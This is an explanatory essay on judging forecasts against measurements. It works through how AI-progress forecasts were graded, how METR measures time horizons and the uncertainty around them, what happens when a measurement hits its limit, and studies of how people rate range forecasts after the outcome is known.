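When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario in early 2026, it estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario, rather than testing whether each prediction had failed. A ratio of 1 means on schedule, and 0.5 means half speed. The overall ratio was about 0.65.

That figure came from grouping the predictions into categories and combining the categories' results. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors preferred categories because 7 of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. They are most uncertain about how capable a given amount of computing power makes an AI, and they can track capabilities directly. This reason is sensible, and they published the other figures for readers who disagree.

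The choice makes a practical difference. In the scenario, the rapid final stage begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months take 32 and the stage begins in December 2027. At 84% it begins in May 2027, and at 58%, the lowest of the category-based figures, in April 2028. (The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and adjusting for this moved their own estimate to mid-2028.)

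All these ratios compare point values and leave out the uncertainty of both the forecast and the measurement, so they can be much less certain than they look. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose 2.5 of the 13 points needed to go from 72% to 85%, a ratio of 0.19. If the 72% and 74.5% scores each came from a single run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% range for the ratio would be −0.13 to 0.51, even though the 10.5-point shortfall from 85% is far too large for noise to explain.

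A ratio also depends on which version of the forecast is used. The AI Futures Project compared the same METR estimates of time horizons (the length of coding task that an AI can complete with a given reliability) with two lines. The estimates were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a line from the group's April 2025 model, and at 0.66 times the pace of the line it had originally published on a graph, which contained an error. The group reported both ratios, since the first is the fairer test of the model and the second is the fairer test of what readers saw.

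The starting point of a forecast can change too. The authors later decided that the scenario had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. A reply on the AI Futures Project blog says this arguably led to the forecast being graded "unfairly harshly", because part of the shortfall came from a wrong starting value and not from slow progress. In the grading, valuations of AI companies were moving at 44% of the predicted speed, but a few months later a reply at Second Thoughts put them about on trend.

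The method still puts benchmark scores, revenue and computing power on a single scale, and it shows the direction and size of a miss, while a test shows only whether the observation falls inside or outside the forecast. It also suits the authors' purpose. They wrote a detailed trajectory, later checked whether events were roughly following it, and then adjusted their forecasts for the speed. For that, an estimate of speed is more useful than a verdict on whether 85% was wrong. But without a range for the ratio, nobody can tell whether 65% is meaningfully different from 100%.

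### Later gradings

The authors' forecasts moved back towards the scenario during 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and found that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging.

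Some of that improvement may come from changes to the grading. The new set left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the 85%, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating the current speed, but the two gradings then aren't directly comparable. The spread from 70% to 90% shows only how much the answer depends on the choice of method, so it isn't a forecast range or a confidence interval.

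By November, Lifland and colleagues had concluded from METR's estimate that reality was five months ahead of the scenario on one metric, how much AI speeds up AI progress. They again compared two point values. In the scenario, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, and algorithms account for about half of all progress, so overall progress is about 1.25 times as fast. The low end of METR's range implies about 1.2 times, which would put reality months behind the scenario.

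## Lopsided ranges and measurements near their limit

Most of the ranges so far were roughly symmetric around the point estimate, but ranges for forecasts of fast growth rarely are. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, predicted the length of software task that the best AI would complete half the time by the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, the 20th percentile about 15 and the 80th about 40, so the range extended about 9 hours below the median and 16 hours above it. In February, METR measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. A few weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative.

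It is hard to tell whether 12 hours in February contradicts 24 hours in December, because neither range is symmetrical, the dates differ, and METR was running out of tasks long enough to test the model.

### Why "plus or minus" fails

METR's range is 61 hours wide, so half its width is about 30. Writing the result as 12 ± 30 gives a range from −18 to 42 hours. This includes negative times, which are impossible, and leaves out everything from 42 to 66 hours, more than a third of METR's range.

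Exponential growth makes a forecast's range lopsided. Suppose the best AI can handle five-hour tasks today, and a forecaster expects that figure to double every 6 months, give or take 2. After 13 months it would be 22 hours at the expected rate, 15 hours if each doubling takes 8 months, and 48 hours if each takes 4. A two-month error in the doubling time therefore makes the forecast 7 hours too high if growth is slower than expected, or 26 hours too low if it is faster.

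On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios. Going from 6 hours to 12 is one step, and so is going from 12 to 24. The base-2 logarithm, log₂, counts these steps in doublings, so log₂ of 2 is 1 and log₂ of 8 is 3. The difference test works as before, with the gap and both uncertainties in doublings:

z = log₂(O / F) / √(forecast variance + measurement variance)

Any other base gives the same z, because changing the base multiplies the gap and the uncertainties by the same number.

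The *log standard deviation* of a lopsided range is the logarithm of the ratio of its two ends, divided by twice the multiplier for its level. Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles, 15 and 40 hours, enclose a 60% range, whose multiplier is 0.84. The ratio 40/15 is 1.42 doublings, so the log standard deviation is 1.42 / 1.68 = 0.84 doublings, which matches the multiplier only by coincidence. One standard deviation is therefore a factor of about 1.8 in either direction. For a 95% range the factor is 3.1, which gives roughly 7.7 to 75 hours.

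This works only if the point estimate is near the middle of the range on a log scale, which is the square root of the product of the ends. For Cotra's forecast the middle is √(15 × 40), or 24.5, almost exactly the median. For Opus 4.6 it is √(5.3 × 66), or 18.7, well above the point estimate of 12, so METR's range is lopsided even on a log scale.

When a range is lopsided, a reasonable approximation is to use only the side that faces the other number. If the measurement came out above the forecast, that is the measurement's lower side, which shows how far the truth could lie below the measurement. The lower side of Opus 4.6's range is a factor of 12/5.3, or 1.18 doublings. Dividing by 1.96 gives a log standard deviation of 0.60 doublings. The upper side gives 1.25, about twice as much.

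The choice of scale hardly matters until one end of a range is several times the other. On a log scale, with the facing sides, the running example gives a z of 1.56 for measurement A and 2.05 for B, the same as before. This is because the forecast range of 80 to 120 is nearly equivalent to "within a factor of 1.2".

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program checks whether each attempt succeeded. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs, regardless of the AI's speed, so it pays professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (the average on a log scale). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can do.

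METR then fits a curve for the AI's chance of success, p, on a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is called the *50% time horizon*. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An AI with an h of 2 hours and a β of 1 would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The formula uses t and h only as the ratio t/h, so time horizons belong on a log scale.

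METR calculates its 95% range with a *bootstrap*, which redraws the data many times to estimate how much a result depends on chance. The suite groups similar tasks into about 80 families. In each round, a program picks families at random, with repeats allowed, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task, and fits the curve again. The range is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

Most of the chance variation comes from the choice of tasks. METR runs each task about six to eight times per AI, but the attempts tend to agree. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in 83% of cases an AI either succeeded every time or failed every time on a given task. METR's kind of curve would predict only about 60% if the attempts were independent. Adding tasks therefore helps much more than rerunning the same ones. According to METR's *Time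 Horizon 1.1*, increasing the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31 cut the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's range from 4.4 times the point estimate to 2.3 times.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% range | Reach below | Reach above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 | ÷ 1.9 | × 1.8 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 | ÷ 1.6 | × 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 | ÷ 1.8 | × 2.2 |
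| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 | ÷ 1.9 | × 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 | ÷ 2.3 | × 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 | ÷ 1.9 | × 3.4 |

(The first four rows are the January 2026 figures. In March, METR corrected a mistake in the curve fitting that had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and the Opus 4.6 figure includes the correction.)

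A main contributor to METR's original paper later described the error bars as about a factor of 2 in each direction, and wider for recent models. A factor of 2 either way at 95% confidence corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.51 doublings. The contributor also had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

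The table shows that the extra width comes from the upper ends, which have moved further above the estimates while the lower ends have stayed about a factor of 2 below them. Once an AI solves most of the long tasks, the few it fails determine where its curve crosses 50%. In some bootstrap rounds those failures hardly appear, so the fitted curve crosses 50% far beyond the length of the longest task.

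### Matching the dates

Cotra's forecast of 24 hours was for the end of December, but the measurement of 12 hours came in February. The measurement is below 24 hours and well inside the forecast's implied range of 7.7 to 75 hours. Neither comparison tests the forecast, because Cotra did not expect 24 hours in February.

The comparison needs the forecast's value for the earlier date. When Cotra made the forecast, the longest measured horizon was Opus 4.5's, about 5 hours, and that model had come out in late November 2025. If growth is steady on a log scale, the forecast on any day in between is

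5 × (24 / 5)^(share of the period elapsed)

Opus 4.5 came out 402 days before the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 followed 73 days later, in early February, which is 18% of the way through that period, so the forecast for that date is 5 × 4.8^0.18, or about 6.6 hours. For late March, when METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, the forecast is about 8 hours. A straight line from 5 to 24 hours would give 8.5 hours by February, because it adds the same number of hours each month and so puts too much of the growth early.

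With the dates matched, the measurement is no longer below the forecast. It is above it by a factor of 1.8, or 0.85 doublings.

Choosing a date for the measurement also takes judgement. METR tested the early Mythos Preview in March and published the result on 8 May. The forecast for 8 May is about 9.5 hours, so using the publication date would understate how far ahead of the forecast the model was. The date when the AI existed is the better choice when the forecast is about what AI can do, as Cotra's was.

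### Running the test

The forecast's uncertainty also has to match the observation's date. Cotra's percentiles describe the end of December, and someone unsure about December is usually less unsure about February, by an amount that depends on the source of the uncertainty.

Much of the uncertainty in Cotra's forecast was about the doubling time. At METR's published long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days, a time horizon of 5 hours grows to about 21 hours by the end of 2026. It grows to 27 hours at the rate since 2023 (one doubling every 165 days) and to 65 hours at the rate since 2024 (one every 109 days). Cotra started from the long-run trend and raised the median a little in case the recent speed-up was real. The error from a wrong doubling time, measured in doublings, grows in proportion to the time elapsed, so after 18% of the period the log standard deviation would be 18% of 0.84,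 or 0.15 doublings.

Horizons also jump when a company releases a strong model, then stay flat for weeks. If these jumps are the main source of error, the standard deviation grows with the square root of time, as it did for the share index, and is 0.36 in February. The table shows z under each assumption and at the two extremes, no spread and the full December spread.

| Spread of the forecast at the earlier date | z for Opus 4.6 (12 hours against 6.6) | z for Mythos Preview (16 hours against 8) |
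|---|---|---|
| None | 1.42 | 2.15 |
| Grows in proportion to time | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| Grows with the square root of time | 1.22 | 1.53 |
| Same as in December | 0.82 | 1.04 |

The February figure alone wasn't enough to reject the forecast. Even an exact forecast of 6.6 hours would have been consistent with it, because METR's range was 5.3 to 66 hours. The Mythos Preview figure comes closer to contradicting the forecast, and would rule out an exact forecast of 8 hours at the 95% level. But Cotra's forecast was uncertain, so the result still falls within it under every realistic assumption, though only narrowly if the uncertainty was mainly about the doubling time.

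The table assumes steady growth from a starting point of exactly 5 hours. That starting point was also measured, so its error should be counted among the errors that models share.

### Better reasons for dropping the forecast

Cotra didn't rely on the 12-hour estimate, and wrote that it shouldn't be taken literally because the range was so wide. One reason Cotra gave for abandoning the forecast was the list of tasks Opus 4.6 had completed. METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than 8 hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

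That is weaker evidence than it sounds. An AI with a 20% chance on each attempt, making six independent attempts at each of 19 tasks, would solve about 14 of them at least once. But the attempts aren't independent, because most AIs either nearly always or nearly never solve a given task. Solving 14 tasks at least once therefore does suggest a success rate above 20%. Opus 4.6 solved four of the 19 reliably.

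A stronger argument is that almost eleven months remained before the end of December, when Cotra's forecast had a median of 24 hours. Getting from 12 hours to 24 takes one doubling, and the forecast implied a doubling about every 5.8 months. For 24 hours to be right, progress would have had to slow to about half the pace Cotra expected. At the expected pace, 12 hours would grow to about 43 by the end of the year, just above the 80th percentile. Starting from the lower end of METR's range, 5.3 hours, it would reach 19, and from the upper end about 240.

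A measurement can be compatible with the forecast for its own date and still justify a new forecast for a later one. The test is whether 6.6 hours was a tenable figure for February. Anyone forecasting December again has a new, uncertain starting point. Its middle is nearly twice as high as the old path, and the uncertainty doesn't make the lower end more likely than the middle.

The estimated growth rate also changed two weeks after the forecast, when METR published results from its larger suite. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the trend since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the trend since 2024. Starting from 5 hours in November, the new rates lead to about 42 and 115 hours, respectively.

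Cotra also pointed to projects outside the suite that would take people weeks or months, such as a C compiler that AI agents had written. These tasks were unusually well specified, so they are weaker evidence about typical software work. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year.

### When the measurement reaches its limit

METR could hardly have confirmed a horizon of 100 hours, because only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it gave the horizon as at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The upper ends of the last two ranges, 66 and 55 hours, are well beyond the length of the longest task, so they come from the shape of the fitted curve.

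A bathroom scale that stops at 150 kg gives the same reading for anyone heavier, so that reading shows only that the person weighs at least 150 kg. It can show that a forecast was too low, but not that it was too high.

Suppose measurement B in the running example came from an instrument that can't read above 125, and it read 125. The gap from the forecast of 100 is then at least 25 and z is at least 2.05, so the measurement falls outside the forecast, perhaps by a wide margin. A forecast of 150, also with a standard deviation of 10, is consistent with the reading, because the instrument would read 125 if the true value were 150. The same arithmetic would give that forecast a z of −2.05 and wrongly count it as an equally bad miss.

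The same mistake is easy to make with METR's figures. If someone had forecast 100 hours for late March, the ordinary test against Mythos Preview's 16 hours, using the upper side of the range, would give a z of −2.9, and the forecast would appear to have failed badly. But the suite had so few long tasks that it couldn't reliably distinguish a 100-hour horizon from a 30-hour one, so the −2.9 is not useful evidence against the forecast. The 2.15 in the table above, which tests a forecast of 8 hours, is still informative because the suite has plenty of tasks around that length.

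When a result is only a lower bound, it is better to ask how much probability the forecast gave to everything above it. If METR had been able to say only "at least 16 hours" at the end of December, Cotra's forecast would have given that result a 76% chance, so the result would hardly have tested the forecast. A forecast with the same spread but a median of 8 hours would have given it a 12% chance, and one with a median of 4 hours less than 1%.

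In a second case, a lower bound was enough to show that a result exceeded the median prediction. Researchers had estimated AI models' "no-CoT" time horizon, the length of task they can do without first writing out a chain of reasoning. From data up to April 2026, their median prediction was that this horizon would pass 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* then tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same tasks. The model solved nearly all of them, so the estimate is rough: between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. Even the bottom of that range is above the prediction for 2028. The exact value makes little difference to this comparison, but it matters a great deal for the next forecast.

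Longer tasks would raise the limit, but they are expensive to create, and Cotra doubts that the measure would keep its meaning for them. Most month-long software projects are collections of shorter tasks that several people could do in parallel, so a large team might finish in days what would take one person months. In METR's suite, the time for one person and the time for a team have been similar for tasks of up to about 20 hours. For longer tasks the two could differ, and a forecaster who predicted "100 hours" would then have to specify which one they meant.

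### What METR's ranges leave out

The bootstrap accounts for chance in which tasks are in the suite, but not for METR's choices in the analysis. In a March 2026 note, METR tried other choices and found that most of them lower the recent models' horizons. The effects on Opus 4.6 are among the largest because its horizon was closest to the limit of what the suite can measure.

| Change to the analysis | Opus 4.6's 12 hours would become |
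|---|---|
| Other reasonable curve shapes | as low as 7.8 hours |
| Only the tasks METR keeps private | 7.2 hours |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | about 10 to 11 hours |
| Correction for noise in the human times | about 8.4 hours, very uncertain |

The shape of the fitted curve matters because failures on easy tasks can raise the estimated horizon. METR's formula predicts that an AI like Opus 4.6 will almost certainly succeed on very short tasks, but the model sometimes fails them. Fitting those failures flattens the whole curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. In the note, changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9.

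The private tasks help check whether a model benefited from seeing the public ones. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of them. The difference came almost entirely from a few optimisation tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor.

Noise in the human times is harder to deal with. The note estimates that 80% of individual attempts by people fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the lengths estimated by staff or experts fall within a factor of 4. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. This noise biases horizon estimates upward near the end of the suite, since the tasks that look longest are more likely to have overestimated lengths. According to the note, correcting for this could lower the top models' horizons by about 30%, but any reduction from zero to 60% is possible.

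Each reduction in the table brings the estimate for Opus 4.6 closer to the 6.6 hours that Cotra's forecast implied for February. The reductions can't be added together, because some of them probably correct the same problem. They would also slightly lower Opus 4.5's estimate of 5 hours, which would lower the forecast's starting point.

METR's horizons can also be too low, because METR ignores the attempts in which people failed. A person giving up after six hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) counted the failures and got horizons 28% to 47% higher. It also found that treating the human times as uncertain widens the ranges by 14%, which would lower z for Opus 4.6 from 1.42 to about 1.25.

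A tester can't simply correct for these errors, because some make the measurement too high, others make it too low, and their sizes are disputed. Running the test with several versions of the measurement is fairer, and a forecast of 6.6 hours passes with every version in the table.

### Errors that models share

If METR's human times are all too long by some factor, every AI's horizon is too long by the same factor. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because a constant factor cancels out in the ratio of two horizons.

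This matters for testing forecasts because most forecasts of time horizons extrapolate from METR's figures. Cotra's did, so an error in the human times affects both the forecast and the measurement, and mostly cancels when the two are compared. The forecast was in effect about what METR would report. A forecast of 24 hours of actual work in a company would have to include the factor of 2.3.

The models also share some of the luck of task selection. If the suite happens to contain many tasks that suit AI, all the models look better. METR says the ranges for comparisons between models are "a bit smaller" than the ranges for single models.

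A paired comparison can detect a difference between two measurements even when their ranges overlap. When METR changed its evaluation software from Vivaria to Inspect in January, it ran the same models on the same tasks with both. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes (49 to 171) with Vivaria and 78 minutes (39 to 150) with Inspect. These ranges overlap almost completely, but when METR compared the scores task by task, the difference was statistically significant for both o3 and GPT-4o. The ranges are wide mostly because a different set of tasks could have been drawn, and here the tasks were identical.

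By the same reasoning, the test of Cotra's forecast is stricter than it looked. The forecast started from Opus 4.5's estimate of 5 hours, which had an upper error of 0.61 doublings. If that error were independent of Opus 4.6's error of 0.60 doublings, the combined uncertainty would be 0.85 and z would be 1.0. A correlation of 0.5 would cut the combined uncertainty to 0.60 and raise z to 1.4. Above a correlation of about 0.75, Opus 4.6 would fall outside the forecast, provided the forecast's growth rate had no uncertainty.

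Nobody has published this correlation. Neither the phrase "a bit smaller" nor the result for the private tasks suggests a value as high as 0.75. Dropping the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% but changed most other models' horizons by 5% to 10%. Much of the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 therefore depends on a few tasks that affected the two models differently. I would still treat the February result as closer to the edge than the 1.42 implies.

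### The November 2026 measurements

METR updated the suite and the chart on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on skills that matter for speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the old suite, and some are more open-ended. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. One task was to design new evaluations for METR, whose staff considered none of the results useful.

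Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, on tasks with checkable answers, the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish work that takes a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the current length is exactly the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast, with six weeks of the year left.

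The forecast for 20 November is about 20 hours, so 40 hours is about one doubling above it. If METR's error is still a factor of 2 each way and the forecast's spread grows in proportion to time, the combined uncertainty is 0.91 doublings and z is 1.1. GPT-6 Astra was already available in September, for which the forecast is about 16 hours, and using that date raises z to about 1.7. The January forecast was too low, but the error was within its own range.

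At one doubling every 3.6 months, 40 hours in late November would become about 52 by the end of the year. That is roughly twice the January median of 24 hours, which Cotra dropped, and half the "over 100 hours" that Cotra guessed instead in March. If METR's figure were too low by a factor of 2, the outcome would be about 100 hours, so it isn't outside the March guess either.

These comparisons cross from one task suite to another, and changing suites can itself shift a model's measured horizon. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one version of GPT-4's fell by 57%. Across the seven models METR compared, the typical shift was a factor of about 1.5. METR's ranges already allow for this kind of change because the bootstrap simulates drawing a new set of tasks, so adding the shift as a separate error would count it twice. But the bootstrap simulates drawing tasks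 of the same kind, so it can't allow for the effect of adding longer and more open-ended ones.

Nguyen and Fithian show how a change in the kind of task can distort the scale. They allow the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI to be curved, while METR assumes it is a straight line on a log scale. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. For some early models, the improved estimates fell outside METR's 95% ranges.

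The relationship is close to a straight line between 30 minutes and the end of the old suite, so this hardly affects a comparison of 6.6 hours with 12. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect newly written, longer tasks to follow the same line. If there is another flat stretch between 20 and 100 hours, models will cross it quickly, and a forecaster who extrapolated a steady doubling time will look too cautious even if they judged the pace of AI progress correctly.

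## What being inside or outside a range shows

The difference test classifies an observation as either inside or outside the range, but the strength of the evidence changes gradually. The table shows the test's results for various readings, using the forecast of 100 with a standard deviation of 10 and measurement B's standard error of 7.

| Reading | z | Chance of a gap at least this large | Surprise, in coin tosses | Verdict at 95% |
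|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.82 | 41% | 1.3 | Inside |
| 120 | 1.64 | 10% | 3.3 | Inside |
| 123 | 1.88 | 6.0% | 4.1 | Inside |
| 124 | 1.97 | 4.9% | 4.3 | Outside |
| 130 | 2.46 | 1.4% | 6.2 | Outside |
| 140 | 3.28 | 0.1% | 9.9 | Outside |

The surprise column shows −log₂(p), the number of heads in a row from a fair coin that would have probability p. Rafi and Greenland (2019) recommend this scale in *Semantic and Cognitive Tools to Aid Statistical Science* to make p-values easier to understand. A reading of 123 is about as surprising as four heads in a row, which have a probability of 1 in 16, or about 6%.

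Observations of 110 and 123 are both inside the range, although the second is three times as surprising. An observation of 124 is outside, although it is only a quarter of a toss more surprising than 123. Rafi and Greenland point out that any p-value from 0.025 to 0.10 is within one toss of 0.05. Measurement A, at 3.1 tosses, is inside the range and measurement B, at 4.6, is outside, but they are only a toss and a half apart and neither is very surprising. The 5-sigma convention in particle physics corresponds to nearly 22 tosses.

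Someone who has to act on the result still needs a threshold, but reporting z along with the verdict lets readers see how close z was to that threshold.

### How people rate a range once they know the outcome

Many people judge a forecast as if the evidence changed abruptly at the edge of its range. In five experiments reported in *The boundary effect* (Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, 2018), participants read forecasts of floods or volcanic eruptions, learned what happened, and rated the forecasts from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct).

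In the first experiment, 250 US residents read that one geologist expected a lava flow of 25 to 35 km and another expected 5 to 55 km. The flow then reached 45, 55 or 65 km, depending on the group. Participants rated the wide forecast about as correct when the flow reached 55 km, the edge of the range, as when it reached 45 km. The rating dropped sharply at 65 km. Telling some participants that both geologists thought 30 km was the most likely distance made no difference.

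The third experiment tested whether being closer to the central forecast could make up for missing the range. Each of 170 Norwegian students saw either a wide range that contained the outcome or a narrow range that missed it but had a more accurate central value. For a flood that reached 8 km, the wide forecast was 2 to 8 km with 5 most likely, and the narrow one was 5 to 7 km with 6 most likely. The students rated the wide forecasts as more correct, whether or not they were told the levels (90% for the wide range and 70% for the narrow one) and regardless of how good they were with numbers.

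The fourth experiment, with 180 students, compared a range with a point estimate. One hydrologist said that a lake would most likely rise by 40 cm, and another said 20 to 60 cm. Ratings of the point estimate fell steadily as the actual rise increased from 40 to 50, 60 and 70 cm. Ratings of the range were about the same at 40, 50 and 60 cm and fell only at 70 cm.

Depending on a forecast's wording, people may not treat the end of its range as a strict limit. In the fifth experiment, 195 students read that experts expected a lake to rise by 20 to 60 cm. They then filled in the rise that one hydrologist would call "most likely" and the rise that another would say "can" happen, most often answering 40 cm for the first and 60 cm for the second. When the lake rose by 70 cm, which was outside the experts' range, the students still rated the statement that it "can" rise by 60 cm as fairly correct.

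Teigen, Andersen and colleagues (2019), in *Entirely possible overruns*, found the same sharp drop when they showed people a probability distribution for a highway's cost. Their participants included employees of a large construction company and judges from district and appeal courts, so the effect isn't limited to students and online volunteers.

### One flood forecast with two ratings

The second experiment, with 248 participants from the US, shows most clearly why the edge is arbitrary. Geologist A predicted with 50% probability that floodwater would extend 4 to 7 km from a river, and Geologist B predicted with 90% probability that it would extend 2 to 9 km. The participants then learned that the water had reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km. All four distances were outside A's range and either inside B's or on its edge. The average rating was 3.17 for A and 6.06 for B.

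If both forecasts are normal distributions, they are almost the same. Both ranges are centred on 5.5 km. Dividing A's half-width of 1.5 km by the 50% multiplier, 0.674, gives a standard deviation of 2.2 km. Multiplying that by the 90% multiplier, 1.645, gives a half-width of 3.7 km, so A's 90% range is 1.8 to 9.2 km. The same method gives B a 50% range of 4.1 to 6.9 km. Rounded to whole kilometres, each converted range matches the one the other geologist gave.

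B's standard deviation is 2.1 km and A's is slightly larger, so A gave each of the four outcomes more probability than B did, by 1% for 3 and 8 km and by 7% for 2 and 9 km. A, whom the participants rated as mostly wrong, had therefore done marginally better. The participants hadn't ignored the stated levels, since 87% of them said that B was more certain.

People may give high ratings near the edge partly because they picture a wide range as flat, with every value equally likely. In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* (Rinne and Mazzocco, 2013), 194 students read ranges for a town's annual rainfall and estimated the chance that next year's total would be within 3, 6 or 9 inches of the average. The ranges had levels of 60%, 75%, 90% and 95%, but all described nearly the same normal distribution. The students' estimates were fairly accurate for the 60% and 75% ranges and too low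 for the 90% and 95% ranges. A flat distribution fitted the answers best for 32 students at the 60% level and 94 at the 95% level, though these counts are rough because each fit used only three answers. Students with better maths scores were more likely to treat the range as flat.

A normal forecast gives more probability to values near the center of its range than to values near the edges. If the outcome is known exactly, the forecast in the running example makes 100 six times as probable as 119, yet the containment rule treats them the same because both are inside the 95% range. The rule does separate 119 from 121, which is outside the range, although 119 is only 1.5 times as probable.

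### Whether the ratings are mistakes

Teigen and colleagues do not call the boundary effect an error. They write that whether a range forecast was accurate "does not have a normative answer". Someone could reasonably count every outcome inside the range as a hit, as researchers do when they check forecasters' ranges. But Teigen and colleagues think it is equally sensible, and perhaps more so, to judge a range by how far the outcome was from its most likely value. It is harder to defend giving one flood forecast a 3 and a nearly identical one a 6.

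People don't always prefer the range that contains the outcome. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) found that participants traded accuracy against informativeness when they ranked estimates. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes one of the questions, which asked how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. One estimate was 140 to 150 and the other was 50 to 300. The right answer was 159, so only the wide range contained it, but 90% of respondents said the narrow one was better.

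The two results are compatible because the questions differed. Yaniv and Foster asked which estimate was better, and Teigen and colleagues asked how correct each forecast was. The range of 50 to 300 was also too wide to be of much use, while a flood forecast of 2 to 9 km is still informative.

Before the outcome is known, people judge forecasters who give wide ranges less favourably. In the lava experiment, 88% of participants thought that the geologist with the narrow range was more certain. *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals*, by Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, reports five experiments in which 923 participants compared wide and narrow forecasts of warming or sea level rise from two fictional teams. Even when asked which forecast was more likely to be correct, only about 40% chose the wide one, although a wider range around the same forecast always has the better chance of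 containing the outcome. Forecasters therefore look more expert with a narrow range when they publish it, but more accurate with a wide one once the outcome is known.

An edge matters if something in the world changes there. At Grand Forks, it mattered whether the river rose above the dikes. In an election, a one-point margin can decide who takes office. Even so, predicting the correct side of such an edge isn't necessarily a sign of skill. Naborn (2024) asked 164 people about two pundits, one who predicted that Smith would win by 9 points and one who predicted that Jones would win by 1. Smith won by 3. People preferred the first pundit, whose error was 6 points, to the second, whose error was 4. But in a simulation with professional forecasts of American football games, forecasters who had picked the winner were about 4% less likely to pick the next winner than those with the smaller error.

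### What an outside result can mean

When an observation falls outside a forecast, the central forecast may have been wrong, the forecast range may have been too narrow, the measurement may be wrong, or an outcome that the forecaster correctly called rare may have happened. The table shows how little it would take for each of these to explain measurement B.

| Explanation | What would account for B | How to check |
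|---|---|---|
| The central forecast was wrong | The best forecast was 102, not 100 | Forecast the same quantity by another method |
| The range was too narrow | The standard deviation was 10.7, not 10 | Look at the forecaster's other ranges |
| The measurement was wrong | The reading was 2 too high, or its standard error was 8, not 7 | Measure again with a different instrument |
| A rare event happened | A 4% chance came up | See whether misses continue |

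Errors this small are common, so you can't tell from B alone which explanation is right. A larger gap makes chance less plausible, but the other three explanations remain. In the muon dispute, the cause turned out to be that the predicted value's error bar was too narrow.

Measurement errors have caused large gaps in physics too. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) describes a German team's 1996 measurement of the strength of gravity that was 50 standard errors from the accepted value. The team took eight years to find the cause, a wrong assumption about one part of the apparatus. In a comparison of water samples, one laboratory reported a radioactivity of 139,352 ± 0.82 when the true value was about 31. At the US standards institute, several measurements of radioactive decay disagreed with other laboratories' for years because a ring holding the samples had slowly slipped over 35 years.

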